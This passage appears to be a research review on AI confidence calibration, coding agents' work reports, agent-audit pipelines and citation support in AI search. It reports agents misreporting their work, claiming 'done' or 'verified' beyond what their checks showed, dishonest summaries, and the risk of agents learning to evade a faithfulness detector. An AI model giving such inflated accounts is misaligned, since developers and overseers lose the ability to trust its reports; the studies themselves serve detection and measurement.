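$$\text{push toward value } i = \pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model writes value $i$, $u_i$ is the average reward for that value, and $\bar{u}$ is the average reward over all values. For a number the model writes one time in a thousand, the push is at most 0.001, even if it is exactly right. The gradient of ConfTuner's loss has the same factor, which may partly explain why Qwen stayed so overconfident.

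In one study, Qwen3-8B continued to use few confidence values after training with RLCR. It got 39% fewer problems right on a hard math benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. The study also reports that AUROC didn't rise during training, but its test results show an AUROC of 0.82 on math after RLCR, compared with 0.72 before. The narrow range of confidence values therefore seems to slow learning more than prevent it.

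To solve this, they train the model to express low confidence before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 40%, so the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. Across all 50 responses, the targets still average 40%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for every target value. It learns only the confidence from wrong responses, so that it doesn't copy their reasoning.

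| Method | Math: ECE / AUROC | Other subjects: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.344 / 0.719 | 0.469 / 0.657 |
| Practice only | 0.142 / 0.799 | 0.255 / 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 / 0.824 | 0.312 / 0.694 |
| Practice, then RLCR | 0.086 / 0.863 | 0.182 / 0.713 |

The practice stage also reduced ECE and raised AUROC for the other four reinforcement learning methods tested. On its own, the practice stage made discrimination worse outside math, even though calibration improved.

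Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reports a failed experiment in which the training examples contained almost no low confidence. He registered in advance a plan for training Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. He had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers.

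AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The registered plan required stopping after this result. The filter had removed 893 questions, most of which had a target of 5%. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always writing "95%".

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter and trained the model again. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not just from practice with the format. But the model now labeled almost every answer either 5% or 95%. Answers marked 5% were right 22% of the time and those marked 95% were right 77% of the time, so the labels were off by about 17 and 18 points. Accuracy still fell to 50%.

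The improved result is promising but needs replication, because it came from one small model, one training run and a change made after seeing the first result. On multiple-choice questions from other subjects, AUROC reached only 0.616. The study's title is also slightly misleading, because "self-consistency" usually means agreement among a model's answers, whether or not they are correct. Cacioli's targets count correct answers, which requires an answer key.

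### Hedges that match the model's own consistency

Other researchers do train models toward agreement with themselves. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, want each sentence's stated confidence to match how consistently the model would support that sentence if asked again. Their training works as follows:

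1. The model writes several responses to a question, with a confidence after each sentence.
2. Software estimates the model's internal confidence in each sentence from how consistent these responses are with one another.
3. A response's faithfulness, $F$, is the share of its sentences where the stated and internal confidence are close.
4. The model predicts $F$ for its own response. Call the prediction $\hat F$.
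5. Responses with above-average faithfulness get extra weight in training, and the weight is larger if the prediction was good.

The faithfulness part of the reward for those responses is multiplied by

$$1 + \bigl(1 - (\hat F - F)^2\bigr)$$

which is 2 for a perfect prediction and 1 for the worst possible one. Smaller rewards for right answers, factual calibration and correct formatting discourage the model from becoming faithful at the expense of accuracy.

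The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and tested on PopQA and nine other datasets, including some on math and science. The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: PopQA / others | Qwen3-8B: PopQA / others |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Same rewards, no extra weight | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.48 |
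| With extra weight for self-prediction | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.83 |

For Qwen, plain reinforcement learning raised the score on PopQA and three other sets but lowered it on the remaining six. With the extra weight, the score rose on all ten. Special prompts and an earlier fine-tuning method averaged 0.63 to 0.67 across the ten sets. With the special prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. In a second stage, another model replaced the numbers with hedges suited to the text, such as "possibly", and the scores stayed almost the same. Human judges strongly preferred these hedges to the repetitive ones from the earlier method.

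A label can be faithful to a model's internal confidence without tracking the truth. Liu and colleagues also report a Brier score comparing internal confidence with correctness. For Llama, the extra weight made labels more faithful but worsened the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26. Gemini's labels were less faithful, but its internal confidence predicted correctness much better, with a Brier score of 0.15.

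### What models learn about their own accuracy

Training may teach a model to report how consistent its answers are, even when it is trained to predict their accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered medicine, arithmetic, and science and other academic subjects, and the models were tested on topics left out of the training.

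They define accuracy as the probability a model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, wherever the right answer lies. With $M$ options and a probability $p_j$ for each,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

This is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Three invented cases with four options show how the two measures can separate:

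| Case | Right option | Three wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| The model is guessing | 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| The model firmly believes something false | 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A label that tracks how consistently a model gives the same answer will rate guesses as unreliable. But it will rate a false belief as highly as a correct answer the model knows, and asking again won't reveal the error because the model will almost always repeat it.

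The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. On medical topics left out of the training, however, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high for many questions that it almost always got wrong, and never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

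Whether confidence tracked accuracy or consistency depended on how similar the questions were to the training data, not on whether they involved arithmetic. After training on arithmetic, models' confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. After training on science or medicine, it tracked consistency on all subjects, including arithmetic. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence tracked consistency more closely and accuracy less closely as questions became less similar to the training examples.

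Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can read its consistency from its own internal state on any question, but can learn its accuracy only from marked examples. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, similarly says that a model can't compute calibration targets by itself because they depend on an outside source of truth. This would explain why the improvements from ConfTuner and RLCR shrink but don't disappear on unfamiliar subjects.

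The experiment is a limited test of labels. The models were small and answered without reasoning. After training, the researchers read confidence from an added component instead of asking the models to state it, so the rise from 0.04 to 0.73 reflects a change in how confidence was measured as well as the training. The finding about consistency doesn't depend on that comparison.

Confident, repeated errors may be common. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each question. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Yet the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement among samples did, with AUROC values of 0.956 and 0.937 for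 stated confidence and 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. Stated confidence can evidently carry information that agreement misses, but 17 errors are too few to show how often it does.

Developers also have to decide what label a false belief should get. When a model always gets a question wrong, Li, He and colleagues set the target confidence at 25% if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and at 0% if ten samples give ten different wrong answers. They chose this because they want the label to express what the model believes. Llama's ECE was lower with this target (0.075) than when the target was the share of right answers (0.102). The drawback for someone deciding what to check is that repeated errors get higher confidence, and asking the question again won't expose them.

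## Whether agents' claims of "verified" and "done" hold up

Coding agents edit files and run commands on their own, often for a long time. The developer then gets a work report, the agent's account of what it did and established, and may accept the work without reading anything else.

### How often work reports contain false claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They randomly sampled 500 sessions, took one report from each session that had one, and kept 435 reports after reviewing which were in scope.

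One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the results. A claim was faithful if the records supported its full scope, the conditions it covered and the software version it described. It was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond them. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful, and claims with missing evidence stayed unresolved. An unfaithful claim can still be true, as when an agent labels "the disk is full" as verified without checking, and the disk is in fact full.

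| Unfaithful claims in the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 273 | 62.76% |
| One | 62 | 14.25% |
| Two | 43 | 9.89% |
| Three or more | 57 | 13.10% |

Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, but most individual claims were accurate. Yang and colleagues don't give a total, but their results for an automatic detector imply that about 484 of 2,356 claims (21%) were unfaithful. At least 336 of those came from the 57 reports with three or more unfaithful claims, so a small group of reports accounts for most of them.

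These developers had agreed to publish their session logs, so they may not be typical. The collection may be missing sessions whose results the developer abandoned, which would make agents look better than they are. Unresolved claims also count as if nothing were wrong with them.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports worse results for tasks that required agents to read a set of files. Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The runs with overclaiming were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted. The rates are higher partly because the definition is broader and counts reports that omit the gap, even if they contain no false sentence.

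AI developers publish few comparable figures, but Anthropic's (2026) system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes some. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized its coding work dishonestly 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. An honest summary can still be wrong if the model missed an error in its work. Progress has also been uneven. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

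### What the false claims were about

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used a different set of cases. They started with 1,221 examples of inaccurate self-reports from an earlier study and kept those in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. They were able to classify 339 of these claims:

| Category | Claims | Example |
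|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although some controls on the page were unchanged |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending to-do files reported when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming one component for silent audio without having isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of an older version |

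A few claims belong to more than one category.

Agents overstate success so often partly because their checks are usually narrower than the user's goal. In 110 of the claims, the agent had left out or failed to fix part of what it said was complete. In 71, the software failed under a condition the agent had said it would handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result, such as a successful edit, as proof that the whole feature worked. In these cases, agents had often done real work but claimed that it achieved more than it did.

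The way the researchers found cases also favors this category. Users notice overstated success because the software still fails. In one session, an agent claimed to have fixed a database problem, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. A wrong explanation of why a fix worked may never cause visible trouble, so nobody challenges it. Yang and colleagues don't break down the random sample by category, so the 69.3% applies only to errors that users caught and agents admitted.

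After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took a median of three user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The slowest tenth of cases took over 32 minutes.

### 225 passing tests and a change in the wrong place

In one session, the agent had to update an existing pull request (a proposed set of changes to a software project). It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". The user objected that the pull request still showed conflicts.

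The agent then looked up which branch the pull request was tracking. The agent had created a new branch in the project's main repository, but the pull request used a branch in a contributor's separate copy. It first tried pushing to a branch with the expected name, which changed nothing. It eventually connected to the contributor's copy and pushed the change there. A final check showed that the pull request contained the change and was ready to merge.

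The tests were genuine, and a signed receipt for the test run would have been valid. But by Zhu and Chang's condition for when a record can settle a claim, the test log could settle only "225 tests pass", not "done", because it would look the same whether or not the change had reached the pull request. Settling "done" required checking the latest version of the pull request itself.

Other agents also claimed more than their checks had shown. One filtered a code checker's output down to a line saying that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean". That line shows only that the checker ran, and a later run found a formatting error. Another agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, got a result in 19 milliseconds and reported that the plugin "should start normally". The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the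 test with the simulated client succeeded but that nobody had yet checked startup in the real program. This wording keeps the agent's evidence and shows the user what to test next.

Agents' claims to have run tests may usually be true. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of how coding agents follow written rules, examined the tool logs of Claude Code and Codex CLI and found that both had run the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. The study also confirmed a few false claims of completion. In one case, the agent reported in the same message that its tests were failing because a software package was missing, which would have warned a careful reader.

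### Checking reports against the logs

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the records that came before it. Its instructions cover the four categories of error, and it returns a judgment with the relevant evidence for each claim. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked it only to find unfaithful claims. They compared both with the human judgments. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

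| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
| Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | 91% | 79% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for errors and one for faithful claims. The error score combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct, and the score for faithful claims is calculated the same way. The difference of 12.64 percentage points has a 95% interval of 9.71 to 15.49.

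A reader who trusted every claim in these reports would be right 79% of the time. Among the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag, 97% were faithful, so "not flagged" would be a much better label than the agent's own assurance. This also makes record-based labeling look more promising than the simpler checks Ozturk and Aydiner tried on live answers, which missed many errors and raised many false alarms.

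FaithDetector may do less well elsewhere. The annotators who judged the claims also wrote the detector's categories, so their judgments and the detector's could share mistakes. Some disagreements between the annotators and the detector were about how much evidence to require. In one, an agent reported that installing software packages had created a certain file. The annotators accepted this as a normal effect of the command, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed. Yang and colleagues also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

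### Whether admitted doubt is more reliable

Agents' admissions of failure might be more reliable than their claims of success, since inventing a failure would not make an agent look successful. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of this in *AgentSWE*. They asked coding agents, running on five models, to build or improve other AI agents. They then compared the final reports from two groups of tasks with what the agents had done, the files they had delivered and the feedback they had received.

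| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completion | 40 | 9 (23%) |
| Admits partial work or failure | 21 | 0 |

In one of the nine contradicted reports, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another, Qwen3.6 wrote that its web research agent was complete and validated and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the evaluator had told it that none of the citations matched.

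If admissions and assurances were equally reliable, all nine contradictions would fall among the 40 assurances only about 1.6% of the time. But this calculation treats the reports as independent, and they came from a few models working on the same 15 tasks. With only 21 admissions, finding no contradictions among them is still compatible with a true contradiction rate of up to about 15%.

The comparison also somewhat favors admissions, because the researchers were looking for unsupported claims of completion, and reports that admit failure contain fewer of them. Agents can be wrong about failures too. In one of the nine contradicted reports, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two test tasks had scored zero in every round, but one had scored 36 and 22. The same report omitted four tasks on which the delivered version had become worse.

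An agent's records may not contradict its report even if what it built doesn't work. Wang and colleagues didn't count a report as false just because the finished agent failed on new cases, and most of the finished agents did badly. The 50 runs that built an agent from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on new cases, and 20 of them scored zero. In a third group of tasks, where coding agents added features to existing AI agents, 13 of the 33 delivered agents themselves reported at least one outcome that their own records contradicted.

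In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 classify how developers had modified reusable instruction packages for agents, and rate its confidence in each classification as high, medium or low. Two authors then reviewed a random sample of 293 records, plus every record with a low-confidence classification. They removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence classifications (82%), but kept 95.9% of all classifications in the random sample.

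Low confidence was therefore a strong warning, but it was rare. The reviewers removed 30 classifications from the random sample, which covered 24% of the records, so they would probably have removed about 125 from the full set. The 31 with low confidence are only about a quarter of those. With high and medium confidence combined into one level, the AUROC is about 0.62, because three quarters of the errors fall in that level. The reviewers also added 136 classifications that the model had missed in the random sample, and these had no confidence label to flag them.

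The 82% may also overstate how often the model's doubts were justified. Low confidence meant that the evidence was indirect or incomplete, and the reviewers removed classifications that the evidence didn't support. The two standards are so similar that some of the removed classifications may have been true. Still, both studies suggest that a user should take an agent's doubts seriously but not assume that the rest of its report is reliable.

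### Real results attached to the wrong thing

The change that went to the wrong branch existed and passed its tests, but it wasn't where the report implied. Two other studies found many errors of this type.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, re-checked ten code fixes announced on AITRAP, a platform where AI agents work on problems together. For six fixes, they found the described code in the file that the announcement named, and for two more they found it elsewhere. They conclude that nobody should accept a "PASS" without an independent check.

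The study's details suggest that most of the fixes existed. Of the two the researchers didn't count as found, one was in a folder outside their search area. The other was in the files they searched, including the one named in the announcement, and they can't explain why their check failed it. Another test required the file to have changed at or after the announcement, so an honest announcement of a finished fix could easily fail it. The researchers were also checking their own platform, and a human author operated the account that made the announcements. With ten cases, the study is useful mainly as an example of how a report can name the wrong location for real work and how a checker can make mistakes.

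Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied numbers in scientific papers written by AI agents. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions had passed the benchmark's integrity check. The researchers compared 211 reported results with the agents' files:

| Judgment | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files support it | 158 |
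| The value appears in the files, but for something else | 47 |
| No support found | 6 |

By this classification, 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. The share was 81% after the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample. Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average error, or a single run's result as the average of several runs. One reported the baseline method's score as the new method's.

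In this study, software that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers' checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files, and tests whether slightly altered values would match equally well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were supported. A language model given the same evidence as the annotators recognized far more of the supported numbers, but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker.

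The label "not certified" would mislead readers who took it to mean "false", because 57% to 72% of the numbers the checker left uncertified were supported, depending on the sample.

The finding that agents misplace numbers more often than they invent them is less certain than it seems, because an invented number has a good chance of matching something in the files by accident and being counted as misplaced. When reported values were deliberately altered, 88% of the altered values also appeared somewhere in the files. Accidental matches probably did occur at least occasionally. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that one step took. The other patterns, such as a baseline score reported for the new method, are harder to explain as coincidence.

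### Auditing from reports instead of documents

An agent's conclusion can also mislead whoever checks its work. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six agents each handled one step and filed a report. Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps and asked another model, the auditor, to find it using either the agents' reports or the raw documents. The reports could include a "suspected origin", the step the agent blamed for the fault.

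When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the auditor found the right step 26.0% of the time from the reports and 63.9% from the documents. When they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, there was almost no gap (63.2% and 63.3%). The gap depended on how often the agents were right, because the auditor usually chose a step that one of them had suggested. The GPT-4.1 mini agents attributed almost every missing record to the first step.

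Arslan then removed the suspected origin from the reports and left everything else unchanged:

| Agents' model and suggestions | Full reports | Reports without suspected origin | Raw documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no agent named the right step | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, an agent named the right step | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no agent named the right step | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
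| Claude Haiku 4.5, an agent named the right step | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

Wrong suggestions made the auditor much less accurate than guessing among the five possible steps, which would be right 20% of the time. Good suggestions helped it, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 they made the reports more useful than the raw documents.

Whether to remove the suggestions depends on how often they are wrong. If $w$ is the share of cases in which no agent names the right step, the average change in the auditor's accuracy is

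$$\Delta = w\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{right}}$$

For the GPT-4.1 mini agents, removing the suggestions gains 41.2 percentage points when they are wrong and loses 14.7 when one is right. Removing them therefore helps if $w$, the share of cases where the suggestions are wrong, is above about 26%. The threshold for Claude Haiku 4.5 is about 25%.

Stronger auditors also did worse when they saw wrong suggestions. On cases where the GPT-4.1 mini agents had all missed the right step, GPT-5 found it 5.0% of the time with their suggestions and 28.1% without them. Claude Sonnet 5 found it 13.5% of the time with them and 52.5% without. In a simulated software pipeline, removing wrong suggestions improved accuracy even more, and removing right ones did not clearly reduce it. Arslan had designed the original experiment to test a different hypothesis, which failed, but he set the rules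 for these follow-up tests before collecting the data.

False alarms misled the auditor too. In 7,996 cases with no fault and no alarm, it never reported a fault. When an agent had wrongly reported one, the auditor identified a faultless step as faulty 34.4% of the time with the GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Arslan suggests recording observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an auditor can examine what an agent observed without seeing its conclusions.

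## Whether citations mark supported claims

The auditor in Arslan's experiment could go back to the raw documents when an agent's conclusion looked doubtful. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can do this only where the answer cites a source. A citation is therefore also a label, because it marks a sentence as one that readers can check against the source.

A citation can mislead in several ways. The source may not exist, or it may exist but not support the sentence. The model may have taken the answer from its training data and picked a matching source afterward. Even when the model did find the claim in a real source that supports it, the source itself may be wrong. Most studies measure only one or two of these failures, so a statistic about "valid citations" means little unless the reader knows which failures the study checked for.

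### Citation precision and recall

Much of the research is about *citation support*, which is whether the cited source says what the sentence says. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four early search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They defined two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence:

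$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{sentences with full support}}{\text{all sentences about the outside world}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{C_{\text{full}} + C_{\text{part}}}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of citations, and $C_{\text{full}}$ is the number that support their whole sentence. $C_{\text{part}}$ is the number that support only part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. An engine that cited every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall but low precision.

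Suppose the engineer with the full disk asks a chatbot how to stop it from filling up again, and gets five sentences about the logging program:

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It starts a new log file every week. [1] | [1] confirms this | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It compresses old files and deletes them after a month. [1][2] | [1] covers the compression, [2] the deletion | Yes | 2 of 2 |
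| Debug logs are ten times larger than normal ones. [3] | [3] mentions only that they are larger | No | 0 of 1 |
| Changing the logging level requires a restart. | No citation | No | none |
| It can also send logs to another server. [2][4] | [4] explains how, [2] doesn't mention it | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%. The engineer needs a different figure, the share of sentences with citations that are fully supported, which is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Neither recall nor precision depends on whether the claims are true. The sentence about the restart lowers recall even if it is correct, and the first sentence raises recall even if page [1] is out of date.

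Liu and colleagues had people judge each AI search engine's answers to 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, possibly because engines that copied closely from web pages had accurate citations but less relevant answers.

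Later that year, the ALCE benchmark required models to cite passages for each sentence and used another model to check whether the passages supported the sentences. Nearly all the newer studies also use a model for this check, which makes large tests practical but adds that model's errors to the results.

### Links that lead nowhere

Whether a source exists is the easiest of these to check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If an address didn't work, they looked for a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A copy meant that the page had once existed. If there was none, they counted the address as invented.

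Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% were probably invented. The researchers call the figures for invented links lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower, because a real page that went offline before anyone archived it would also count as invented.

Deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. The higher rate doesn't seem to apply to such agents in general, because the study included only two, and Google's, which invented 13.3%, supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search.

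Newer models seem to invent fewer links. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 real prompts to recent models. Among the links that the recent models took from their search results, the share that was probably invented was 0.2% for GPT-5.3, 0.1% for Grok-4.3 and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the improvement comes from a stricter definition, because Amani and colleagues counted a link as invented only if the server reported that the page didn't exist, while Rao and colleagues also included timeouts and server errors.

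Software can catch most of these errors. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of failed links fell below 1% for each. It had been 16.0% for GPT-5.1 and 4.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because websites blocked it or had paywalls. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

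Asking a model whether a reference is valid works much less well. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 bibliographic references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. The models could search online, but they were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

Models also make many mistakes when they have to supply full references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave a reference that was correct in every field in 48% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference about half the time because it couldn't supply reliable details, yet 21% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated a smaller share, 13%, although it often got the authors wrong.

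### Real pages that don't support the sentence

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports on questions from a set of 130. Software matched each citation to the sentences it covered and retrieved the page. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. These are the results for seven of the models:

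| Model | Links that work | Pages on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The links almost always lead to a relevant page, which may reassure readers enough that they don't read it. But for several of these models, the page supports the specific facts only about half the time. Newer versions weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet improved from 52% to 59% from version 4.5 to 4.6.

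The scoring was strict. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences without one, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge also gave the same score to claims that the cited page contradicted and claims that it didn't mention, so these figures don't show how many statements were false.

Allowing more searches made citation support worse. With at most two tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited facts and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, support fell to 17% and 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine many of them. Longer research may also produce more specific claims, which are harder to support.

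Results from inside such systems fit the first explanation. In a deep-research system, several agents search, take notes and pass them on to a main agent, the orchestrator, which assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared what each agent wrote with what it had received, in three open systems. They sorted the errors into four main types:

- *Hallucination*: nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
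- *Uncited input reliance*: the sentence is based on material that came without a citation.
- *Uncited output*: the material had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- *Insufficient citations*: the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

Agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest errors, in 1% to 15% of their sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that summarized all the documents from a search at once made errors in 62% of its sentences. The main agent introduced 85% of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports, and only about 31% of those were hallucinations. In the rest, the system had support for the sentence but had lost or never recorded the source. Telling the main agent to avoid uncited material and giving it raw excerpts instead of notes raised citation recall by about 5%.

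These figures depend on a judge model whose labels matched human annotators' for 76% of sentences. But they suggest that when a sentence has a bad citation, the system often had evidence for it.

### Exact quotes that leave something out

Citing a whole web page leaves readers to find the relevant passage, so some systems require an exact quote. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections from four clinical guidelines and 222 questions about them. The models had to attach an exact quote to every claim. Software checked whether each quote was in the guideline. A judge model then decided whether the quotes supported every point in the claim, seeing only the question, the claim and the quotes.

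| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims the quotes fully support | Claims with full support after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 98% | 72% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately, but most of its quotes covered only part of the claim. For example, a quote might support a recommendation without mentioning which patients it applies to. The last column shows that the sections the model had read usually contained the missing support. A clinician who read only the quote would therefore often miss evidence that was available in the guideline.

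GPT-5 mini had the best score in Zhang and colleagues' study and the worst of the seven models in Onweller and colleagues' table. Zhang and colleagues gave models a few relevant sections, while Onweller and colleagues had them search the open web and write a report. A model's performance on one kind of citation task may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another.

Smaller models also have trouble copying text. In *VetScore* (2026), a test on veterinary questions, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched the source exactly, compared with 42% for Mistral Small 4. More than 14% of Mistral's excerpts were at least partly fabricated.

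Other medical studies have found similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues report that SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of the web sources that models cited for medical questions, found that half or more of the responses lacked full support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 real papers that three open models cited in answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases and partly supported it in 47%. It was the wrong paper in the remaining 16%, although this figure was 11% with a second judge model.

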